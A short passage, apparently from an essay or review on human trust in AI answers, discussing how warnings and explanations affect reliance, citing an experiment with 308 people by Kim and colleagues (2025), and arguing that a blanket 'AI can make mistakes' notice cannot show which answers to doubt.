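Even random warnings help users who can check the answers, as they seem to have helped the people answering medical questions, though accurate warnings would help far more. Users who can't check benefit only from accurate warnings, and random ones leave them worse off. None of the experiments varied both the accuracy of the warnings and the ease of checking, so this account still needs a direct test.

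Explanations mostly make people more trusting, partly because they come with right and wrong answers alike. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports another experiment, with 308 people, in which Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong ones. A contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt a particular answer, and they can notice it without expertise in the subject.

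The same reasoning counts against a notice that "AI can make mistakes". It appears beside every answer, so it can't show people which answers to doubt, and people don't have time to check them all.
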